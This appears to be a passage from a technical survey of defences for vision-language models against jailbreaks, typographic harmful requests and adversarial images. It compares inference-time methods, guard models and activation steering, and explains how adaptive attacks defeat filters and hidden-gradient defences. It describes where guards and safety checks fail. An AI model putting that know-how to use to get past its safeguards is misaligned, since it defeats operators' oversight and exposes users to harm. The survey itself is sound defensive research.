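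Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on LLaVA 1.5 with pictures of written harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. The share of harmless replies rose from 48% to 90%, and from 49% to 86% when the pictures combined words with a generated image. Some of this improvement comes from the instruction in the last step, because without ECSO only 82% of the model's replies to text-only versions of the requests were harmless. Removing the picture also matters. On VLSafe, 92% of replies were harmless without the picture, compared with 86% when the model received both the picture and its description.

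ECSO converts the picture to text, which achieves little if the language model inside the VLM would answer the harmful question in plain text. Gou and colleagues used 8 of the benchmark's 13 categories for their main results because language models did poorly on the other five even without pictures.

With ECSO, LLaVA 1.5's score on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, fell only from 64.6% to 64.2%, but ECSO had replaced the picture with a description in just 1.2% of the questions. Refusing to answer those questions would have lowered the score to 63.8%, so the descriptions saved a little under half of the correct answers that refusals would have lost. This estimate is rough because it involves a few dozen questions at most, but it suggests that a description often omits what the user needs.

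The description is more useful when the user's question guides it. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks about two elephants, and the guided description includes where each one is standing. A general caption leaves this out, and the model answers wrongly. Even a guided description is a poor substitute for a medical scan, a floor plan or a page of handwriting, where the model may be unable to put the important detail into words.

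The self-check is ECSO's main weakness. In the original paper, LLaVA 1.5 judged its own answers with over 95% accuracy. But when Zhang and colleagues used the same check to screen inputs to MiniGPT-4, it caught only 136 of 400 attacks and flagged 29 of 600 harmless requests.

*ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) also found that ECSO offered little protection against optimised attacks. An adversarial image combined with adversarial text made LLaVA 1.5 give unsafe replies 97.5% of the time without a defence and 95% with ECSO. One likely reason is that the model still receives the adversarial image when it judges its answer, so the image can interfere with the judgement too.

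### Scoring and rewriting unsafe replies

Ding and colleagues' method, ETA, keeps the picture and uses other models to judge safety. CLIP first scores the picture by comparing it with a list of unsafe subjects. The VLM then answers as usual, and a reward model, a language model trained to score replies, rates the answer's safety. ETA intervenes only if both scores indicate a problem.

When it does intervene, the VLM starts a new reply with a fixed phrase such as "As an AI assistant," which makes a refusal or a careful answer more likely. It then writes five versions of each sentence and keeps the best one. From the second sentence onwards, the score for a version of sentence $i$ is

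$$s_i+\frac{1}{i}\,u_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the reward model's rating of the reply so far and $u_i$ is CLIP's measure of how well the sentence matches the picture. The match with the picture counts for less as the reply gets longer, so safety increasingly decides the choice. The researchers designed it this way because models often open with a refusal, write "However" and then give the harmful answer anyway. On one set of harmful requests, the opening phrase alone lowered LLaVA 1.5's rate of unsafe replies from 46% to 31%. Adding the sentence-by-sentence choice lowered it to 17%.

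The table compares the two methods on the smaller LLaVA 1.5, with 7 billion parameters, using Ding and colleagues' tests.

| Measure | No defence | ECSO | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, FigStep | 58.6% | 37.4% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe replies, adversarial image and text | 97.5% | 95.0% | 22.5% |
| MMBench accuracy | 64.6% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| TextVQA accuracy | 58.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Seconds per MMBench question | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

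ETA looks better on almost every measure here. An exception is FigStep on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, which produced unsafe replies 15.0% of the time with ECSO and 22.6% with ETA. The timings are for ordinary questions, which rarely trigger a rewrite. A rewrite must take considerably longer, because it involves writing five versions of every sentence.

To avoid false alarms, ETA intervenes only when both the image and the reply trigger a warning. If the image looks innocent, the user gets the original reply, however harmful it is. A thief's photograph of a bicycle lock would probably pass the image check, so a low score for the reply would make no difference. An operator could act on either warning instead, but would then intervene more often on harmless requests.

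### Rewording the question

The methods in the last two sections aim to prevent forbidden content, whereas PDA (paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation) deals with wrong answers. It changes the question and leaves the picture as it is.

A language model first rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. If the user wants to know whether a picture shows jeans or a T-shirt, for example, a simpler question might be which part of the body the garment covers. The language model writes these questions without seeing the picture, so a perturbation can't influence them. The VLM then answers all 15 questions. The language model combines each group of three answers into one, and the five results go to a vote.

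Voting helps only if most of the individual answers are right. If a question has two possible answers and the errors are unrelated, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time when each has a 40% chance. The rewording therefore has to make the individual answers more reliable. In Xu and colleagues' test, voting over repeated answers to the same question raised accuracy under attack only from 45% to 49%, while PDA raised it to 75%.

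PDA barely changed accuracy on unattacked photographs (86% to 87%). On ImageNet-D, it raised accuracy under attack from 25% to 57%, but also raised accuracy on unattacked pictures from 63% to 76%, so some of the gain under attack may come from asking better questions rather than from undoing the perturbation. The same may be true of the gains on closed models. On adversarial ImageNet-D pictures made using LLaVA, PDA raised GPT-5's accuracy from 67% to 76% and Claude's from 61% to 70%.

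The attacks also seem weak. At a budget of 8/255, the undefended LLaVA still answered 39% of the questions about photographs correctly, whereas the strong attack Malik and colleagues used at the same budget reduced their ordinary version of LLaVA to zero. The benchmarks differ, but PDA might do much worse against a stronger attack. Xu and colleagues did test attacks optimised against many rewordings at once, and accuracy on photographs stayed at 70% or above.

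The full PDA method raised the response time of the larger LLaVA 1.5 from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. A simpler version, which only rewords the question and takes a vote, took 5.5 seconds. On the smaller LLaVA 1.5, this version raised ImageNet-D accuracy under attack from 27% to 57% and accuracy on photographs from 47% to 58%. Combined with random alterations to the picture, the full method reached 80% on photographs and 67% on ImageNet-D, the best results in the comparison.

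### Guard models

Guard models differ in what they can check. Meta's Llama Guard 4 accepts text and pictures and can check both requests and replies. LlavaGuard checks pictures against a written policy, and Google's ShieldGemma 2 checks them for sexual, violent and dangerous content. GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes longer but may help when the harm depends on the picture and text together.

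A guard on the input can block a request before the main model starts, or run at the same time to save the user from waiting. It has to interpret images at least as well as the main model. If the main model can read faint or tilted lettering and the guard can't, a harmful request written that way gets through. A text-only guard is at an even greater disadvantage. The evaluator that Guo and colleagues tested missed most of the harmful requests written in pictures.

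An output guard can check a reply for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon, without identifying whether a perturbation, a line of text or a clever question drew it out. But the guard may need the image to understand the reply. For example, "Turn it to the left until it clicks" sounds innocent unless the image shows someone else's safe. Checking replies also delays them, unless the operator accepts the risk of showing the user part of a harmful answer.

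Guard models can stop many existing attacks, but newer attacks get past them more often. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard substantially weakened earlier automated attacks on GPT-4o, while a newer attack stayed relatively effective even though it had not been adapted to either guard. Although GPT-4o is an old target, both guards are fairly recent.

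In a long conversation, a user can reveal a harmful purpose gradually, over several pictures and messages that each look acceptable alone. *LLaVAShield* argues that guards designed for single messages are limited in this setting, and introduces a dataset of 4,484 labelled conversations to address this. A guard that reads the whole conversation can connect the messages, but it has more to process at every turn.

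Checking repeatedly also increases false alarms. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are unrelated. Over a conversation of 20 messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%.$$

The detector in *The Safety Reminder* illustrates the risk of flagging harmless requests. It scores each request several times and flags it if any score crosses the threshold. It was over 90% accurate on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, but most of its errors were harmless prompts flagged as attacks. An accuracy of 90% on this test would allow up to 80 of the 400 harmless prompts to be flagged.

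Guards that screen for forbidden content don't catch wrong answers, because wrong answers usually break no rule. Detecting injected instructions requires guards built for that purpose, such as those in Anthropic's agent tests.

### Which attacks each mechanism can address

The table's entries for untested combinations follow from how the mechanism works. The table omits patches because none of the results in this section involve them.

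| Mechanism | Perturbation that causes a wrong answer | Perturbation that jailbreaks | Forbidden request written in the picture | Picture and text harmful only together | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction | No | Little | Yes, on many older models | Partly | Slightly |
| Cleaning the picture | Partly | Partly | No, if the letters are large | No | No, if the letters are large |
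| Comparing answers (JailGuard) | Partly, if the answers vary | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly, if the agent's responses vary |
| Description (ECSO) | No | Little | Yes, if the model refuses the same request in text | Partly | No |
| Scoring and rewriting (ETA) | No | Yes, in its own tests | Yes, in its own tests | Not if the picture looks innocent | No |
| Rewording (PDA) | Yes, against the attacks tested | No | No | No | No |
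| Guard on the input | No | Partly, if the typed request is openly harmful | Yes, if it can read the words | Only if it judges both together | Only if built for injections |
| Guard on the output | No | Yes, if it recognises the reply as harmful | Yes, if it recognises the reply as harmful | Partly, and better if it sees the picture | Only if it checks actions against the user's task |

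## Defences that act inside the model

Some inference-time defences change the vectors a model computes between reading a request and answering it, while others change the probabilities from which it picks each word. Most of these defences are based on the finding that adding any picture, even a blank one, to a harmful request makes a VLM less likely to refuse. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested this with the harmful typed requests in VLSafe. LLaVA 1.5 gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of the requests without a picture, 61.5% with the original, innocent pictures and 56.9% with a blank one, so what the pictures show can't be the main cause of the increase.

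### How a picture moves the internal state

A language model processes its input in layers, and the smaller LLaVA 1.5 has 32 of them. After each layer, the model has a vector for every token. Researchers usually study the vector for the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first word of its answer from it. Write $h(x,t)$ for this vector at a chosen layer when the input is a picture $x$ and a text $t$, and $h(t)$ for the same vector without the picture. The shift is the difference:

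$$\Delta h = h(x,t)-h(t).$$

Liu and colleagues plotted these vectors in two dimensions and found that inputs with pictures clustered clearly apart from text-only inputs. They argue that the model learned to refuse while processing text, and that adding a picture moves its internal state out of the region where those refusals work.

The shift also has a consistent direction. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (July 2026) measured the shift at three layers in each of five open models. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. At every layer, each prompt's shift pointed at least partly in the average direction. Harmless pictures and jailbreak pictures also moved the state in similar directions, with a cosine similarity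 of at least 0.75 at every layer and 0.95 in the paper's main example. A defender can therefore estimate the direction in advance and correct for it.

### Three explanations of the shift

Researchers disagree about which part of the shift does the damage. Liu and colleagues' method, CMRM (cross-modality representation manipulation), treats everything that the mere presence of a picture causes as unwanted. It estimates this effect with a blank picture $x_0$ and subtracts it at every layer:

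$$h_{\text{new}} = h(x,t)-\alpha\,\big[h(x_0,t)-h(t)\big].$$

A blank picture has no content, so in theory the subtraction leaves the information about the real picture intact. With $\alpha=1$, CMRM cut LLaVA's unsafe replies on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, while the model's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. Using a single direction for all requests took less time than computing the effect separately for each one and was nearly as good, with 5.4% unsafe replies. With $\alpha=2$, the correction was too large and the model malfunctioned.

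Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that only part of the shift concerns safety, and that this part makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. They trained a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe text requests using the model's internal vectors. It labelled about 70% of unsafe requests with pictures as safe.

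Their method, ShiftDC, compares the picture with a written caption, so that the two inputs contain roughly the same information. It also needs a safety direction $s$, which is the average vector for safe text requests minus the average for unsafe ones. ShiftDC then removes only the part of the shift that lies along $s$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h(x,t)-\frac{\Delta h\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s .$$

Suppose the shift is $(3,4)$ and the safety direction runs along the first axis. ShiftDC reduces the shift to $(0,4)$, keeping the second component, which may encode what the picture shows.

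On LLaVA 1.5, ShiftDC cut FigStep's success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%, while the MM-Vet score barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4. It was less effective against MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine words and a generated image, cutting the success rate from 70.5% to 43.6%. The model also gave harmful answers to 49.2% of those requests when they were plain text, so a method that restores text-based refusals can hardly do much better than that.

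According to *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a jailbroken model still recognises that a request is harmful but does not refuse it. The researchers took harmful requests with pictures, averaged the model's internal vectors separately for those it refused and those it answered, and computed the direction from the first average to the second. Their method, JRS-Rem, removes the part of the representation shift along this direction, but only if the shift's cosine similarity with the direction is above 0.2. For harmless requests the similarity is usually below 0.1, so the method leaves most of them unchanged.

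They also tested whether the direction causes the behaviour. Removing it cut the success rate of Hades attacks on LLaVA 1.5 from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equally large random component left it at 84.2%. Pushing the state the other way made the model answer up to 80% of the harmful requests it had refused, compared with at most 1.6% for a random push. This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal in that model.

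The evidence that the model recognises the harm is weaker. Wei and colleagues found warnings in many harmful answers, but they searched for phrases including "please note that", which is also common in harmless answers. The difference from Zou and colleagues' account may also come from the test data. Zou and colleagues studied requests whose harm was partly or wholly in the picture, while Wei and colleagues mainly studied requests with openly harmful text. A model could easily miss harm that depends on the picture but notice it in openly harmful text. JRS-Rem did less well against Hades on LLaVA 1.5 when the harm was only in the picture, cutting the attack's success rate from 67.0% to 35.3%.

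These methods have less to correct in newer models. Without a defence, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered only 2.4% of the openly harmful Hades requests. With JRS-Rem, it answered 0.9%.

### Steering step by step

Yin and colleagues used the simplest form of steering, which corrects a single layer:

1. Collect some calibration requests and pair them with harmless pictures. The audit used 50 to 97 for each layer.
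2. Run the model on each request with and without the picture, and subtract the two vectors at the chosen layer to get $\Delta h$.
3. Scale every $\Delta h$ to length 1, average them, and scale the average to length 1. The result is the direction $d$.
4. When a user sends a new request, run the model as far as the chosen layer and replace the vector $h$ with

$$h_{\text{new}} = h-\|\Delta h\|\,d ,$$

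where $\|\Delta h\|$ is the length of the shift for that request.

5. Let the remaining layers run as usual.

Calibration takes minutes on one graphics processor, and the subtraction takes almost no time. Measuring the length of the shift requires an extra run without the picture, but an operator can use the average length from calibration instead. ShiftDC is slower because the model has to write a caption first.

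### The July 2026 audit

Before the audit, researchers had usually tested each correction on its own, often on one type of model. Yin and colleagues compared five candidates on the same prompts:

- the average shift that a harmless picture causes, as in the steps above;
- a refusal direction, computed from text requests that the model refused and text requests that it answered;
- an attack direction, which is the average shift from jailbreak pictures minus the average shift from harmless ones;
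- a random direction;
- a written instruction to ignore the image, with no change to the internal state.

They tested the four changes to the internal state on five models (LLaVA 1.5 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral), at an early, a middle and a late layer of each. The paper calls these 15 combinations of model and layer cells. The attacks came from FigStep, Hades, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV. Any large enough change might disrupt a model and alter its refusals, so all four changes had the same size, and the random direction shows how much of an effect comes from disruption alone.

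The main example uses layer 16 of the smaller LLaVA 1.5 and 63 harmful requests. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused as text. When the same requests came with a jailbreak picture, the model refused only 16% of them. Subtracting the average shift at that layer raised refusals to 62%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left them at 16%.

The average shift beat the random direction in 13 of the 15 cells, or 11 after a stricter correction for making 15 comparisons. It worked better in later layers, where refusals rose by 54 to 79 percentage points, compared with 6 to 29 points in early layers.

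The size of the correction's benefit is less certain, because the researchers identified refusals by looking for set phrases at the start of the answer. By this method, the undefended models refused 11% to 32% of the requests with pictures. When a language model judged the answers instead, that range rose to 81% to 95%, and the average improvement from the correction fell from 41 percentage points to 8. The average shift still beat the random direction in 13 cells, so the direction does seem to matter, but the jump from 16% to 62% may largely reflect a change in how the answers begin.

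The next table gives averages over all 15 cells from a separate run that compared the candidates. Accuracy loss is measured on 98 multiple-choice questions about Chinese culture from MMBench, and the last column counts the cells in which a candidate was on the Pareto front for refusals and accuracy.

| Candidate | Rise in refusals (points) | Loss of accuracy (points) | Cells on the Pareto front |
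|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the image | 26.7 | 1.4 | 9 |
| Attack direction | 25.9 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Average shift | 21.9 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Refusal direction | 17.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Random direction | −1.0 | 0.7 | 2 |

No candidate was best on every model. The average shift and the attack direction were joint best on LLaVA 1.5, the instruction was best on Qwen2.5-VL, and the attack direction was best on Qwen2-VL. On Pixtral, the average shift and the instruction were both on the front at all three layers. The instruction's figure is for an emphatic version in capital letters. A plain version raised refusals by only about 8 points on average and slightly lowered them on LLaVA.

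The counts call for some caution because the random direction was on the front at two Pixtral layers, even though at one of them it made the model refuse less often. It reached the front because accuracy happened to rise by three or four questions out of 98. The researchers estimate the measurement noise at about 2 points and warn against reading much into smaller differences.

When the accuracy test was repeated with 190 English questions, none of the candidates changed average accuracy by more than half a point, and the instruction's earlier 4-point loss on Pixtral disappeared. The average shift's largest loss was 2.6 points, also on Pixtral. The average shift and the refusal direction have identical accuracy figures in every cell of both tests' results, although they affected refusals quite differently. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of figures may be wrong.

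The main result also varied between runs. In the comparison run, the average shift at layer 16 of LLaVA raised refusals to 35%, rather than the 62% in the main result. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the comparison run including the calibration prompts as well as new ones. This explanation isn't convincing, because including calibration prompts would normally make a correction look better.

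The audit compares types of direction and does not directly test the published methods, so its results are not a good basis for choosing between CMRM and ShiftDC. Yin and colleagues call the refusal direction "CMRM-like" and the attack direction "ShiftDC-like", but neither label fits the original papers well. CMRM subtracts the shift that a blank picture causes, so it is closer to the audit's average shift. ShiftDC's direction is derived from text requests, like the audit's refusal direction.

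### A direction for each model

A direction calibrated on one model did not work on another. Yin and colleagues could test this only on the larger LLaVA 1.5 and Pixtral, because both use vectors of 5,120 numbers. At matching layers, the two models' directions had a cosine similarity of at most 0.04. LLaVA's direction lowered Pixtral's refusal rate, for example from 30% to 15% at the early layer, and Pixtral's direction left LLaVA's refusal rate unchanged at 40%. Each test had only 20 prompts, but the result is what we would expect from Gupta and colleagues' argument about rotated coordinates.

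Directions transfer better within a model than between models. Wei and colleagues computed directions from three collections of harmful requests, and the success rates on LLaVA 1.5 differed by less than 2 points. An operator would therefore have to recalibrate after changing models, but probably not for each new attack of a familiar kind.

Yin and colleagues list other limits. They tested only open models, because closed services do not expose their internal vectors. They calibrated on one mix of requests, so new languages or picture styles might need a new direction. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know the direction and so can't design a picture to avoid it.

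### Steering only when a request looks harmful

A defence can first estimate how dangerous a request is, instead of correcting every request by the same rule. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this without using the picture's shift. It runs the model with and without a safety phrase such as "As an AI assistant," and takes the difference between the two resulting vectors. To remove noise, it strengthens the part of this difference that lies along a few directions common to many requests and weakens the rest.

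A small trained classifier then estimates the probability $p$ that the request is malicious, which sets the strength of the steering:

$$\alpha=\alpha_0\,(2p-1).$$

If $p$ is 0.9, SafeSteer pushes the state towards caution with strength $0.8\,\alpha_0$ and starts the answer with the safety phrase. If $p$ is 0.1, the strength is $-0.8\,\alpha_0$, which pushes the state the other way to make the answer more informative. For LLaVA 1.5 the researchers set $\alpha_0$ to 1, so for a near-certain attack the added vector is about as long as the state itself, and a mistake by the classifier could do a lot of damage.

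SafeSteer cut the average success rate of eight kinds of attack on LLaVA 1.5 from 62.8% to 5.9%, and the model's MM-Vet score rose from 28.1 to 29.8. On Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and the MM-Vet score was almost unchanged, at 52.5 compared with 52.6. With SafeSteer, LLaVA took 2.05 seconds to answer ordinary questions instead of 1.71.

Zeng and colleagues also added the parts one at a time, and the results show that most of the improvement came from the safety phrase rather than steering. The phrase alone cut the attack success rate to 21.2%, which is nearly three quarters of the total reduction, but it also cut the MM-Vet score to 9.2. Using the phrase only when the classifier flagged a request brought the score back to 27.8 without raising the attack success rate. Adding steering then lowered that rate to 5.9%.

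So the method depends heavily on its classifier, which separated attacks from MM-Vet questions almost perfectly. Harmless requests that look dangerous would be a harder test. If the classifier mistook one for an attack, the method would bring back the safety phrase that made ordinary answers much worse.

### Changing the choice of words

Decoding defences adjust the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the model picks one. Immune, which Ghosal and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a reward model that scores how safe a continuation would be. In simplified form, it favours tokens $v$ with a high value of

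$$\log p(v)+\lambda\,r(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's own probability, $r(v)$ is the safety score and $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts. Suppose a model would begin its answer with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 5% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the safety score for "Sorry" is 3 points higher, "Sorry" becomes about 20 times more likely relative to "Sure" and overtakes it. The same thing happens on a harmless request if the reward model wrongly prefers a refusal.

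Other researchers' tests of Immune are discouraging. Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, found that it cut the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks on LLaVA 1.6 from 38.9% to 9.4% but halved the MM-Vet score, from 41.9 to 21.2. On a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, *SafeRI* (2026) reports that Immune lowered both the average safety score, from 86.6 to 82.3, and the general score, from 67.9 to 61.9. Both teams were comparing Immune with a method of their own, so they had little reason to tune Immune well.

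CoCA compares the probabilities that the model computes with and without a written safety principle, then amplifies the difference. It needs no reward model, but it computes two sets of probabilities for every token, which helps explain why it was so slow in the earlier comparison. It seems to do little harm to ordinary ability. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL scored 64.4 on MM-Vet without CoCA, 64.1 with it and 63.6 with ShiftDC.

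*The Safety Reminder* also acts while the model is writing. It inserts a soft prompt, made of trained vectors, partway through an answer, so the model can still stop after it has begun to comply. This suits models that detect harm late, as Wei and colleagues think many do.

*SafeRI* turns its intervention on or off for each token. On Qwen3.5-9B it raised the safety score from 86.6 to 88.9 and left the general score almost unchanged, at 67.6. A trained add-on that was always active reached a slightly higher safety score, 89.4, but the general score fell to 60.4. Much of the loss of ability in these methods may therefore come from unnecessary interventions.

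### Do safety and ability conflict?

Han and colleagues argue that the poor fit between the image encoder and the language model produces a bias that weakens both refusals and ordinary answers, so removing it should improve both. To test this, they pushed the model's state further in the direction of the bias. Attacks succeeded more often and ordinary answers got worse. The model sometimes answered "No" to every yes-or-no question.

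Their method, TBOP, collects the shifts that a blank picture causes across many prompts and finds the 32 directions that account for most of them. If the columns of the matrix $V$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the correction is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-VV^\top h .$$

The term $VV^\top h$ is the part of the state that lies along the 32 directions. TBOP removes all of it at the last layer, so it doesn't have to estimate how large the shift is for each request.

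The table shows the results for two sizes of LLaVA 1.6. MME is a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, with a maximum score of 2,800.

| Measure | 7 billion parameters, before → after | 13 billion parameters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench attack success | 38.9% → 5.1% | 32.9% → 2.6% |
| Hades attack success | 39.1% → 5.5% | 28.9% → 1.7% |
| MM-Vet score | 41.9 → 44.0 | 45.6 → 50.0 |
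| ScienceQA accuracy | 57.2% → 63.1% | 59.8% → 65.2% |
| MME score | 1,715 → 1,870 | 1,773 → 1,799 |

Han and colleagues calibrated the method on parts of MM-SafetyBench and MME and tested it on the rest of those two benchmarks. The gains on the other three benchmarks are therefore better evidence, and they are large enough to take seriously.

The claim that both problems share one cause is harder to accept. Calibrating on harmful requests alone cut attack success to 7.1% and still raised the MME score, which supports the claim. But calibrating on ordinary questions alone cut attack success only from 38.6% to 36.5%. If one bias caused both problems, calibrating on either set of prompts should have revealed it.

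TBOP acts at the last layer, after the model has finished processing the picture and only has to turn the vector into word probabilities, so the correction can't improve how the model processes the picture. It may instead remove a bias in how the model answers, such as a tendency to say "No". In that case, a model without that bias would benefit less.

*GuardAlign* (2026) reports that its method made LLaVA 1.5 both safer and slightly better at answering questions about pictures. How well a defence preserves general ability also seems to depend on the choice of calibration data. The projection method in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) preserved it better after the researchers added a second source of harmless pictures.

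The audit is consistent with these results because Yin and colleagues did not test TBOP, and their conclusion that no correction is best everywhere doesn't rule out a given model becoming both safer and more capable. In the comparison, the average shift raised Pixtral's refusals by 28 to 60 points with no measurable loss on the Chinese questions. Robust classifiers are subject to the accuracy bound described earlier, but no theorem makes a trade-off unavoidable here. The conflict between safety and capability seems to depend on the model, the direction and how often the defence intervenes.

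It also depends on who does the testing. Three teams measured CMRM's effect on ordinary ability:

| Tested by | Model | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, who designed it | LLaVA 1.5 | not tested | 68.0% → 66.1% | not tested |
| Wei and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 | 32.1 → 15.3 | 64.0% → 45.2% | 1,755 → 680 |
| Han and colleagues | LLaVA 1.6 | 41.9 → 41.1 | not tested | 1,715 → 1,815 |

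Wei and colleagues tested the same version of CMRM on the same model that its designers had used, but found severe damage and much less protection. No one has explained the difference. Until someone does, operators should treat published figures for any of these methods as a reason to run a trial, but should not expect the same results.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

The audit measured ability only through multiple-choice questions, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that these may not detect worse fluency or answers that no longer match the picture. A model that can no longer describe where the furniture stands in a room may still pick "kitchen" from four options. A multiple-choice answer also requires only one correct letter, whereas a small disturbance in a long answer can cause an error that affects every later sentence.

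Some of the audit's results suggest that its test was too coarse. The random direction was as large as the other corrections but lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. Telling models to ignore the image lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, although they did far worse on the same questions without the image, so they evidently didn't follow the instruction. A user who asked for an open-ended description might have seen different effects.

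Wei and colleagues' tests of ShiftDC on LLaVA 1.5 show the same problem. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, stayed at 64%, but the score on MM-Vet, which requires written answers, fell from 32.1 to 30.0. The MME score fell by about a tenth. Losses are especially hard to detect with ScienceQA because 2,224 of its 4,241 test questions have no picture, and a defence that corrects only the effect of pictures can't change the answers to those.

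Zou and colleagues also tested ShiftDC for false alarms on MME, MM-Vet and everyday instructions, and found an increase of at most 1.6 points. *MOSSBench*'s questions would be a better test, because a correction that moves the model's internal state towards refusal is most likely to go wrong on requests that were already close to being refused.

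## Adaptive attackers and certified guarantees

Researchers often test a new defence on previously published attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls such tests "of very limited utility" because researchers developed and tuned those attacks on older defences. An attack may fail against a new defence only because its settings no longer suit the target.

Adaptive attackers test a defence more rigorously because they design the attack around it. They still have an advantage over the defender, because they need only one method that works, while the defender has to show that none does.

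### Defences that only hid the gradient

An attacker optimises a perturbation by following the gradient (slope) of the loss. If a defence makes the gradient useless, the attack stalls and the defence appears to work, even though all the adversarial images still exist.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust against white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some used operations with no useful gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed from one run to the next, or chained together so many computations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large.

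When the researchers adapted their attacks, six of the seven defences failed completely and the seventh failed partly, within the perturbation budgets the defences' designers had chosen. Four of them classified none of the attacked pictures correctly. Adversarial training, which doesn't hide the gradient, held up better. One version kept 47% accuracy on a set of small photographs at a budget of about 8/255.

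Several ways of cleaning a picture have the same properties. JPEG compression rounds numbers off, some methods alter the picture at random, and diffusion purification repeats a computation many times. Their success against ordinary attacks may therefore overstate how well they would do against adaptive ones.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of hidden gradients. For example, an attacker who has the weights may do worse than one who doesn't, or allowing larger changes to the image may not make the attack more successful. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the list does not capture every case.

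Adaptive testing can still miss a defence's weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes successful attacks on 13 published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all 13, and the paper concludes that attacks must be tailored to each defence.

### Retesting language-model defences

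In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. They retested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using automated attacks and a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

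Every type of defence in the study did badly against adaptive attacks. Two defences that reword or rearrange the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against a model trained to ignore injected instructions from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Another defence relied on a secret check, but the secrecy helped only a little. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% when they did.

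The study has limits. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests the automated attacker received the filter's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal. They wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, not how many resources it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

None of the tests involved images, so the results are only indirect evidence about VLMs. But VLM defences also rely on safety instructions, further training and filters, and attackers can optimise an image more easily than text. There is little reason to expect these defences to do better against adaptive attackers.

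### How researchers have tested VLM defences

Some VLM defences have been tested against attacks designed for them. Researchers tested robust encoders such as FARE by optimising perturbations directly against the models that used them, and tested ADPO, which uses perturbations in safety training, in a similar way. Tests of PDA, which rewords the user's question, included perturbations optimised against many rewordings at once.

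Other results come from fixed attacks. JailGuard's designers used attacks that had already worked on the undefended model, and the steering audit by Yin and colleagues used existing benchmarks. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* added two standard optimisation attacks, PGD and AutoPGD, to its fixed benchmarks. Such attacks are informative if the researchers optimise them with the defence switched on, but optimising them on the original model only produces another fixed set.

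An operator choosing between two defences cannot assume that the one with the lower published attack success rate is safer. A rate of 15% under a well-designed adaptive attack may be more reassuring than 1% on an old benchmark.

### What repeated attempts do

A success rate for single attempts can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

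$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p=1\%$, the chance of at least one success in $n=100$ attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. About 300 attempts raise it to 95%. If a better defence cuts $p$ to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which may take little extra effort if a program makes them.

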